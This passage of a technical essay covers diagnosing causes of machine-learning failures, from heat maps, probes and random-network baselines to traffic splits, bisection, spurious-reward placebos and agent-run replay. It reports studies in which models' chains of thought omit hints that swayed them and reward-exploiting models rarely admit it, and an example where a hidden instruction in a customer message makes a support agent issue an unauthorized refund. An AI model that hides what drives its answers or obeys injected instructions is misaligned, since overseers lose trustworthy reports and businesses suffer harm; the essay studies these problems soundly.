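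The experiments with planted shortcuts used small networks and a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, so their percentages don't carry over to current language models. The suppressor problem generalizes more easily because it comes from the structure of the data and arises even in a perfect model with two inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same algebra as the judge example and says that the problem extends to common explanation methods. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues report that two extensions of the pattern method, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, have improved results on nonlinear benchmarks with known answers.

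### What people conclude from explanations

The 2022 study also tested people. Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, the output of a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, in a control condition, only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group in the dark. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

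| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had TCAV scores and knew about possible spurious signals rejected the spurious model. Among participants who hadn't been told about the signals, the median rating fell by a point, to a neutral 3, with either SmoothGrad or TCAV, and didn't fall without an explanation. The paper's conclusion that none of the methods worked for this group is therefore a little too harsh on those two, but a team under pressure to release a model might well go ahead after a neutral rating. Influential training examples made no difference to the median, even for participants who knew about possible signals.

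The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests why shortcuts are especially hard for people to catch. In it, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They firmly rejected models with mislabelled training data or accidentally reset weights, mainly because they could see wrong breed names, and they rarely relied on the heat maps. For the model that had learned the backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map, and some testers still recommended it. A model with a shortcut gives right answers as long as the shortcut holds, so testers don't see the wrong labels that would lead them to reject it. Dogs may be a special case, because most people can tell when a breed name is wrong. For an unfamiliar task such as reading X-rays, testers might have to rely more on the explanation.

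Professional data scientists can also misjudge explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, examined how they use SHAP and the InterpretML package, whose models add up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers interviewed six practitioners about common problems in their work, watched 11 try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197. According to Jude's summary of the study (2020), data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Both tools can assign importance to a suppressor, so a data scientist who trusts them too much could easily mistake a useless feature for a cause.

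More experienced users may be warier. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 23 data scientists and observation of their work, curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution guided the experts. Caution could keep experts from believing a false alarm, but efficiency could lead them to stop investigating at the first explanation that fits what they already suspect.

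## Explanations from inside the model and from the model's own words

Engineers can also look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the model writes text, they can read its reasoning or ask it to explain a failure. This evidence can still lead an engineer to mistake a correlate for a cause, even though it may seem closer to the cause than a heat map.

### What a probe can show

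A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property from a network's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a property that is either present or absent, a linear probe calculates

P(property present) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are the probe's weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. TCAV starts by training this kind of classifier.

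Suppose the ticket model misroutes many tickets in Portuguese. An engineer trains a probe on the model's activations to tell Portuguese tickets from Spanish ones, and it is right 96% of the time on new tickets. This shows that the activations contain information about the language, but she can't yet conclude that later layers use it to choose a topic. The two languages use different words, so almost any processing of the text would leave traces of the language in the activations.

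### Removing the property

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the output changes. The original method trains a linear probe and then removes the part of each activation list that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and the probe now gives every input the same score. The property might still be encoded in another direction, so the researchers train a new probe and repeat the process until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

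*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic properties, such as part of speech, from a language model and measured how well it still predicted words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment, found broadly similar results, and reported that the original removals clearly hurt performance.

Removing anything from a network may damage it, so the method needs a control. Suppose removing 40 directions to erase part of speech lowers accuracy from 60% to 35%. If removing 40 random directions lowers it to 55%, only 20 of the 25 points lost are evidence that part of speech matters. In the 2020 paper, the researchers also removed directions that predicted arbitrary labels. Accuracy fell then too, but more slowly than when they removed a real property.

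Even if erasing a property lowers accuracy, the model may not have used that property. If most Portuguese tickets are about customs fees, erasing the language also erases some information about customs, and the model may have needed only the customs information. The 2025 paper uses two removal methods that should be more precise, but even they can't fully separate two properties that nearly always occur together.

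If removing part of a network doesn't lower its performance, that result is also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the same answer.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis, deliberately leaving out a correction for multiple tests, and found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

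*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. It cites studies in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights:

- Heat maps still looked reasonable after researchers randomized a model's weights.
- Probes read linguistic properties accurately from random representations.
- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, found features that seemed meaningful.
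- Causal methods found circuits (small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour) or matched the network's activations to an algorithm it had never learned.

Probes can succeed on a network with random weights because the network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. If the network turns "terrible" into the same random list of numbers each time, a probe can learn that those numbers usually occur in negative film reviews.

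The paper therefore recommends using random networks as a baseline. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many random copies, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper tried this on BERT and on Pythia-160M, another small language model, with 100 random networks each time:

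| What the probe had to read | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did better | No layer was distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers did better |
| Coordinates of places (Pythia-160M) | Far better | The final layers did better |

For the place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) and randomized only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Much of the apparent map was therefore already in the embeddings.

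The paper points out that 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below 5%. That is true for one test, but an engineer who tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. The paper also claims that no dead salmon can survive a comparison with fully randomized networks, but its formula guarantees only that a test at the 5% level will pass at most one random network in 20.

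### What the random-network check leaves open

If a property is easier to read from a trained network than from random ones, training made it more readable, but the network may not use it. The paper calls correcting these artifacts "a low bar". For example, training could separate Portuguese from Spanish more clearly just because customers who write in the two languages write about different topics.

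A model may still be using a suspected shortcut even if a probe does no better on it than on a random network. If the model relies on one word, a random network may represent that word just as clearly, so the probe would do equally well on both. The comparison measures what training added to the activations, but the engineer wants to know what affects the output.

Even interventions may fail to single out one explanation. The paper gives an example in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off one component doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. An engineer who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

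A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output would find two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, but a different intervention would. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, so the right explanation includes both. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

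The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they score mistakes. An explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. In the example, if the only question is what the network outputs for each input, the circuits A, B and A-with-B all have zero error. Adding questions about setting A or B leaves only the last. The paper asks researchers to report their uncertainty, compare the result with explicit alternatives such as random networks or shuffled labels, and list every explanation that fits equally well.

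The paper also answers the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics, by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) favour statistics but treat explanations as descriptions of a function, with no causal claims. In response, the paper argues that a claim such as "this component does this step" is about what would happen under an intervention. That seems right for debugging, where the purpose is to find out what to change. Others judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper calls for a baseline there too, but an explanation that leads to a repair that works on new cases has passed a harder test than beating a random network.

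### Whether written reasoning mentions the real cause

A language model's chain of thought looks like a record of how it reached its answer. Researchers can test this by planting a cause they know about:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
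3. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer, it acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

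These results don't show that models became more open between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The rates also depend on who judges the reasoning. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

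| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

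The gap for the professor's opinion probably exists because a model can mention the professor and then defend the answer for other reasons. The phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the opinion may not.

Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. In a sixth condition, Young moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If that many answers switch to the target by chance under every hint, chance would explain more than a quarter of the switches in the table's first row but only 6% of those in the last. Models have no influence to acknowledge when they switch by chance, so the true acknowledgment rate for the first hint could be noticeably higher. Asking every question a second time without a hint would measure these chance switches.

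A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, found that hints almost never appeared in the answer alone. Young describes the gap as suppression, but the prompt only asked the model to select an option, so the hint may be missing simply because the answers were brief. Either way, an engineer should save the reasoning as well as the answer.

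Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A team whose training accidentally rewards a shortcut therefore can't count on finding it in the chain of thought. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Such reasoning can suggest a cause to test, but the absence of a cause from it is only weak evidence against that cause.

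### Root-cause reports written by language models

Teams increasingly give a language model their logs and ask it to write the root-cause report. The report can be well written and still present a symptom as the cause. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), users could not upload files because someone had changed a load balancer's configuration. The model's output correctly identified the affected feature but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database".

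The report still scored well on automatic measures that count words shared with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "Users could not upload files due to a load balancer change" and a model writes "Users could not upload files due to a database fault". Eight of the model's ten words match, even though the stated cause is wrong.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) tested six open models on 300 faults in two cloud applications. On the easier application, the best model got both the component and the type of fault right in its first diagnosis 31% of the time. On the harder one, the best result was 3.5%. The models were fairly old and had at most 104 billion parameters, so current ones may do much better.

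One error on the researchers' list is "confused provenance", in which the model blames the component that observed a symptom. Yet runs with this error were more likely to contain a correct diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues explain that every run had to give three diagnoses, so a correct first one could appear alongside a poor second or third. An engineer who mistook this correlation for causation would conclude that making the error helps the model reach a correct diagnosis.

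*AgentTrace* (2026) tested a language model on finding the earliest faulty step in failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of the model's 173 wrong answers, 47.4% named the step where the error became visible, mistaking the symptom for the cause. This figure comes from a single baseline.

Models may also name a cause when nothing is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave three diagnostic agents false complaints about 72 healthy computer networks. The agents correctly found that the reported symptom wasn't there, but sometimes kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame. They reported a fault in 24%, 16% and 11% of their completed runs. The agent with the most false alarms also scored highest for basing its reasoning on evidence, so well-supported details don't guarantee a sound conclusion.

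A correct diagnosis can also rest on poor reasoning. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations by language model agents and found that even when the agents located the fault, they often failed to work out how it spread. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a related study of programming agents, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests reached the right fix through a chaotic or unverified process. A team that checks only the final answer can't tell these successes from well-founded ones.

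Sometimes the logs don't contain enough evidence for anyone to find the cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates such cases from faulty reasoning by giving a second agent the correct answer and asking it to trace the evidence back to that cause. If the agent finds no path, the study labels the case ambiguous. An agent that knows the answer may invent a convincing path, though two reliability engineers agreed with the study's labels.

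An agent can create the evidence for its own diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that test a connection to a service on the wrong port. The connection fails, and the agent may then treat that failure as a symptom of the original incident.

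## Testing a suspected cause by changing it

A heat map, a probe or a written report can suggest what causes a model's failures. Engineers can test the suspected cause directly by changing it and checking whether the failures change. They can do this in several ways, each of which can mislead them differently.

### Randomized traffic splits

A randomized traffic split assigns each customer to the old or new version at random, so a confounder can skew the comparison only by chance, and this skew tends to shrink as the test grows. The difference in accuracy estimates the new version's average effect on the traffic during the test. If the new version includes three changes, the split can't show which of them affected accuracy.

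The team can easily overestimate how much data it has by treating requests from the same customer as independent. Suppose each version serves 200 customers who send 20 requests each, and both versions are right about 90% of the time. If all 4,000 requests per version were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points. But some customers write harder tickets than others, so results from the same customer are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large and the standard error is 1.5 points, which would make a 2-point difference weak evidence.

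Dropping requests after the split can also undo the randomization. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 requests right, including 5 of the 10 hardest. The new version does equally well on the other 90 but times out on the 10 hardest. If the team scores only completed answers, the new version gets 85 of 90 right, or 94%, and looks better than the old version's 90% although it gives customers five fewer correct answers. Counting timeouts as errors lowers its score to 85%.

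If the two versions share a server and one slows the other, the team could instead pick one version at random each hour to handle all traffic. It would then have to treat each hour, not each request, as one observation.

### Reverting a change and searching the history

Reverting a change tests whether undoing it now stops the failures, but the process of reverting often changes other things too. Suppose a memory leak gradually slows the model server until requests time out, and the team reverts yesterday's prompt change and restarts the server to load the old prompt. The timeouts stop because the restart freed the memory, and they will return in a few days. If the team had restarted the server with the new prompt still in place, the timeouts would also have stopped, showing that the restart alone was enough.

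Failures can also stop by coincidence. If the team can tolerate more failures on a small share of traffic, it can reapply the change there and revert it a second time. Coincidence is much less likely if the failures return and then stop again.

A change may have caused a problem even if reverting it doesn't fix the problem. For example, if a faulty labelling tool wrote wrong labels and the team trained a model on them, restoring the old tool doesn't change the trained model.

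When there are many recent changes, engineers can use bisection to find the one that caused the problem. They test the version halfway between the last known good version and the first known bad one, rule out half of the changes based on the result, and repeat. Searching 1,000 changes this way takes about ten tests.

Bisection is reliable only if every test result is correct. If each test is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten results in a ten-step bisection are right only 35% of the time. Taking the majority result of five runs at each step raises this to 92%, but requires 50 runs instead of ten.

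The method also assumes a single transition from good to bad. Suppose six changes spread over the history each lower accuracy by one point, from 90% to 84% in total, and the team counts anything below 87% as bad. The search will find the change that lowered accuracy from 87% to 86%, which accounts for only a sixth of the loss. If accuracy fell because the customers' tickets changed, the cause isn't in the software's history. Testing the oldest version on today's tickets first would reveal this.

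### Ablation

Anthropic ablated part of the software around a model when it removed individual lines from Claude Code's system prompt. When a team instead ablates one of a trained model's inputs, the result depends on whether the team retrains the model. Suppose the ticket model takes the customer's region as an input. Blanking that field in the finished model lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%, but a new model trained without the field reaches 89.5%, because it learns to get most of the same information from the customer's language and address. To explain last week's errors, an engineer needs the first test, because it shows how much the existing model relies on the field. To decide whether to keep collecting the field, the engineer needs the second test, because it shows how much the field adds to the other inputs.

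### Placebo controls and random rewards

A placebo copies everything about a change except the part that is supposed to have the effect. If reverting a prompt requires restarting the server, restarting it without reverting the prompt is a placebo.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with random rewards as a placebo. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards.

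Other model families didn't respond this way. Random rewards lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 6.4 points, and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier account on Interconnects by one of the co-authors, gives Qwen's gains as 15.8 points with random rewards and 24.6 with correct ones. That gap of 8.8 points is similar to the 7.7 in the later version. Without random rewards as a placebo, a researcher would have credited the correct rewards with the whole gain.

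Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because wrong answers are as likely to be rewarded as right ones. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a bias in the training algorithm, GRPO, which amplifies habits the model already has. GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. For a token with a probability of 90%, the ceiling would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever is already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code without running any, and these solutions tend to score better. Training with random rewards made them more common.

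In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem word for word.

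Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Correct rewards improved the model's accuracy on these, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly lowered it. They conclude that this rules out Qwen's mathematical ability as the explanation. This conclusion is too strong. The new problems are long calculations, which differ from competition problems in more than being new, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

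The Minerva Math benchmark also complicates their explanation. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the problems. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that scores changed most under spurious rewards on Minerva and MATH-500. The model may have remembered Minerva's answers without remembering the exact wording of the questions, but the completion test gives no evidence of that.

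Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format. Training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several such papers. They argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

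*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the evidence of contamination comes only from test sets such as MATH-500, and suggests that random rewards mostly make the model's choices less varied. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each, and got different outcomes. Luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain the difference, so the cause must be what the checkpoints had already learned. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. It also reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

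A 20-point gain on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new reward is weak evidence that the reward works. The team should train another copy of the original model with random rewards and test both trained copies on problems newer than the model.

### Two changes that interact

Suppose the support company makes two changes in the same week. Change A lowers the limit on the length of the model's input, and change B adds a page of instructions to the prompt. Either one leaves room for most tickets, but together they cut off the ends of many. The team measures accuracy under all four combinations:

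| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 90% | 89% |
| With A | 88% | 80% |

Together, changes A and B lower the score from 90% to 80%, a drop of 10 points. Starting from 80%, reverting A alone raises the score by 9 points and reverting B alone raises it by 8, which adds up to 17. Starting from 90%, adding A alone lowers the score by 2 points and adding B alone lowers it by 1, which adds up to 3. The sums differ because 7 points of the drop occur only when both changes are present.

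Bisection would identify whichever change came second as the cause. If A came first, accuracy went from 90% to 88% to 80%, so B appears to have caused 8 points of the drop. If B came first, A appears to have caused 9.

Shapley values average over the two orders:

- A: ½ × 2 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 points
- B: ½ × 1 + ½ × 8 = 4.5 points

These add up to the total loss, because each change gets its own effect plus half of the shared 7 points. They divide responsibility for the loss but don't predict the result of any repair. For example, reverting either change alone would not gain 5.5 points. If the team can revert only one change, it should use the table, which favours reverting A. A better repair might keep both changes and shorten the instructions.

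Measuring every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations. Adding each change alone to the old version and removing each alone from the new one takes only 22 measurements for ten changes, including the two starting points. If the two sets of effects differ, some of the changes interact. Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a simple effect, because it combines four scores. With 400 separate tickets for each combination, the 7-point interaction has a standard error of 3.4 points.

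### Replaying an agent's run

A team that has saved an agent's run can rerun it from any step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool for finding the step that caused a failure. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent committed to it in the previous step.

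To test step k, the tool keeps all earlier steps as they were and has the same model choose step k again from the same information. It then lets the run continue, repeats this many times, and estimates

P(bad outcome | step k resampled)

The effect of the step is the difference between this probability and the original outcome. The tool can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the conversation or switch to another model. *DoVer*, which Qi and colleagues describe in their survey, likewise tests a diagnosis from logs by intervening and replaying the run.

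Resampling a step also changes everything after it. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and then writes a message, and that it makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. In a run where it decided wrongly, resampling the decision lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 30%. Resampling the harmless look-up has the same effect, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Resampling the message leaves the rate at 100%. Shah calls this problem a confound, although it arises because the intervention changes more than one step, not because of a common cause.

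Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This "point of commitment" is the last step at which a new choice could still have rescued the run. In the example, this rule correctly identifies the decision.

The rule can select the wrong step if the agent has a later chance to recover. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake at step 2, and a check at step 5 catches such mistakes only 20% of the time, so resampling step 5 rescues one run in five. The diagnosis then depends on how many reruns the team has the compute to run. With 100 reruns, the effect will be clear and the rule will select step 5. With ten, the interval will usually include zero and the rule will probably select step 2.

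Resampling also can't find a mistake that the agent always makes. If the hidden instruction works every time, every rerun ends in a refund and no step shows an effect. The team would have to remove the instruction from the message and rerun the agent to see that it was the cause.

For failures that need two mistakes, the tool estimates Shapley values by holding different sets of steps at their original actions and resampling the rest. Shah tested this on an artificial run with a known answer. The outcome is bad only if both of two steps go wrong, and the reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The correct value for each step is then

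½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The tool estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The method that resamples one step at a time overcounts here. By the same arithmetic, it would give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, which add up to far more than the total. In another artificial run, with three steps, it correctly identified the middle one as decisive.

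These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold. Shah reports no accuracy on real failures, such as those in Who&When. Replay also requires tools without lasting effects, because a real tool could issue the same refund a hundred times, so the demonstrations use simulated tools. If a language model judges the outcomes, its errors add noise. The number of model calls also grows quickly with the length of the run. Resampling every step of a 50-step run 20 times would take 25,500 calls.

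### When the past cannot be rerun

A team can't send last month's customers through the system again under different conditions. But if the team knows the causal graph, it may be able to estimate how much of a drop in accuracy came from each change in the data.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from the fact that a causal graph splits a joint distribution into separate mechanisms:

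P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how the outcome changes. The result depends on the order of replacement, so the method averages over all orders with Shapley values. *Why did the Model Fail?* applies the same idea to a model's performance.

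Suppose 80% of support tickets used to be simple and 20% complicated. The model labelled 95% of the simple ones and 70% of the complicated ones correctly, so its overall accuracy was 90%. This month 40% are complicated, and the model labels only 60% of those correctly because the company has changed its labelling rules. Accuracy on simple tickets is still 95%, so overall accuracy is 81%.

The team can estimate the effect of the new mix alone by reweighting last month's tickets. It counts each complicated ticket twice (0.4 / 0.2) and each simple one 0.75 times (0.6 / 0.8), which gives 85%. With only the new labelling rules, accuracy would be 88%. The Shapley values are

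- new mix: ½ × (90 − 85) + ½ × (88 − 81) = 6 points
- new labelling rules: ½ × (90 − 88) + ½ × (85 − 81) = 3 points

Reweighting works only if last month's data contain every kind of ticket that appears this month.

*Why did the Model Fail?* tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The researchers trained it on hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew age should be one cause of any drop in performance. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This improvement is better evidence that age was a cause than the attribution alone, although the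 researchers had created the fault themselves.

A wrong graph can assign the blame to changes that never happened. Suppose the company decides that complaints about lost parcels now count as "shipping" and no longer as "refunds", while customers write exactly the same tickets as before. The label depends on the text:

text → label

With this graph, the method finds one change, in how labels follow from text. If the team assumes that the topic causes the text, the method will find two changes: customers write about shipping more often, and they write about it differently. *Why did the Model Fail?* reports this pattern in a simulation where only the relationship between input and label had changed. The method attributed the failure entirely to that relationship when given the correct graph, but divided it between two changes when the graph was reversed.

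Ignoring the relationships between variables can be worse. In another test, researchers changed how strongly the colour of a digit was linked to its label, which worsened the performance of a model that relied on colour. An analysis that looked at each variable separately never identified colour as the cause, because each colour remained as common as before.

Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well their method tolerates a wrong graph. They used it to compare men's and women's incomes in US census data and found that the incomes differed mainly because men and women with the same education had different occupations. Their graph combined a statistical search with their own judgment about the direction of the arrows, so the finding depends on that judgment.

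### Causal graphs learned from metrics

Engineers who don't know the causal graph may hope to learn it from monitoring data. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) tested nine methods for learning graphs on simulated data. Each graph was scored with F1, which combines the share of its arrows that are right with the share of the true arrows that it finds. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect graph. On one set of graphs with ten variables, a method called FCI scored 0.76 ignoring the direction of the arrows and 0.50 counting it. With 50 variables, those scores fell to 0.47 and 0.31.

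They then tested 21 ways of finding the root cause of a failure. The table shows some results for faults that overloaded a service's processor. Each score is the share of failures in which the true service was among the top k candidates, averaged over k from 1 to 5:

| Method | Builds a causal graph | Online Boutique (12 services) | Train Ticket (64 services) | Train Ticket, failure time off by 60 seconds |
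|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 0.25 | 0.07 | – |
| PC with PageRank | Yes | 0.34 | 0.07 | – |
| RCD | Yes | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CausalRCA | Yes | 0.97 | 0.53 | – |
| CIRCA | Yes | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| NSigma | No | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| BARO | No | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Most methods that learned a full graph and then searched it did little better than random choice. NSigma and BARO, which only compare each measurement before and after the failure, did best on the large system. But NSigma and CIRCA became useless when the assumed failure time was a minute late. CIRCA was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn its graph from data instead of building it from known calls between services, as it normally does.

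The tests may favour methods without a graph. A fault that overloads one service's processor will probably change that service's own measurements most, which is the kind of change BARO is designed to detect. On simulated data in which a fault altered the relationship between variables, BARO scored 0.22, below random choice at 0.30, while RCD scored 0.89. No method in Pham and colleagues' comparison did well in every test.

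Later work on service failures, including Pham's 2026 test on ten real failures, hasn't strengthened the case for learned graphs. Qi and colleagues observe that most evaluations of methods that diagnose language model agents from their logs still measure whether the method names the right agent or step, and seldom whether the diagnosis leads to a successful repair.

### Choosing the cheapest test

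Tests on stored records usually take the least effort, so a team can start with those and run an experiment only if they don't rule out the suspected cause. The team should keep looking after it finds the first error.

| Possible error | Cheapest test | Result that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Measure the same slice again on new cases | The difference disappears |
| Shared trend | Correlate week-to-week changes | The correlation disappears, given enough data to detect a real one |
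| Selected cases | Add a random sample of successful requests | The association disappears or reverses |
| Confounder | Compare cases with the same value of the suspected third variable; if it is unrecorded, split traffic at random | The difference shrinks or reverses |
| Reversed direction | Check which event came first; if that is unclear, change the suspected cause for a random share of traffic | The failures came first, or don't respond |
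| Misleading explanation | Edit the highlighted feature in other inputs | Few answers change |
| Wrong change blamed | Restart without reverting, then revert and reapply the change | The restart alone helps, or the failures don't return |
| Interacting changes | Add each change alone to the old version and remove each alone from the new one | The two sets of effects disagree |
| Inactive ingredient | Repeat the whole procedure with a placebo | The placebo works about as well |
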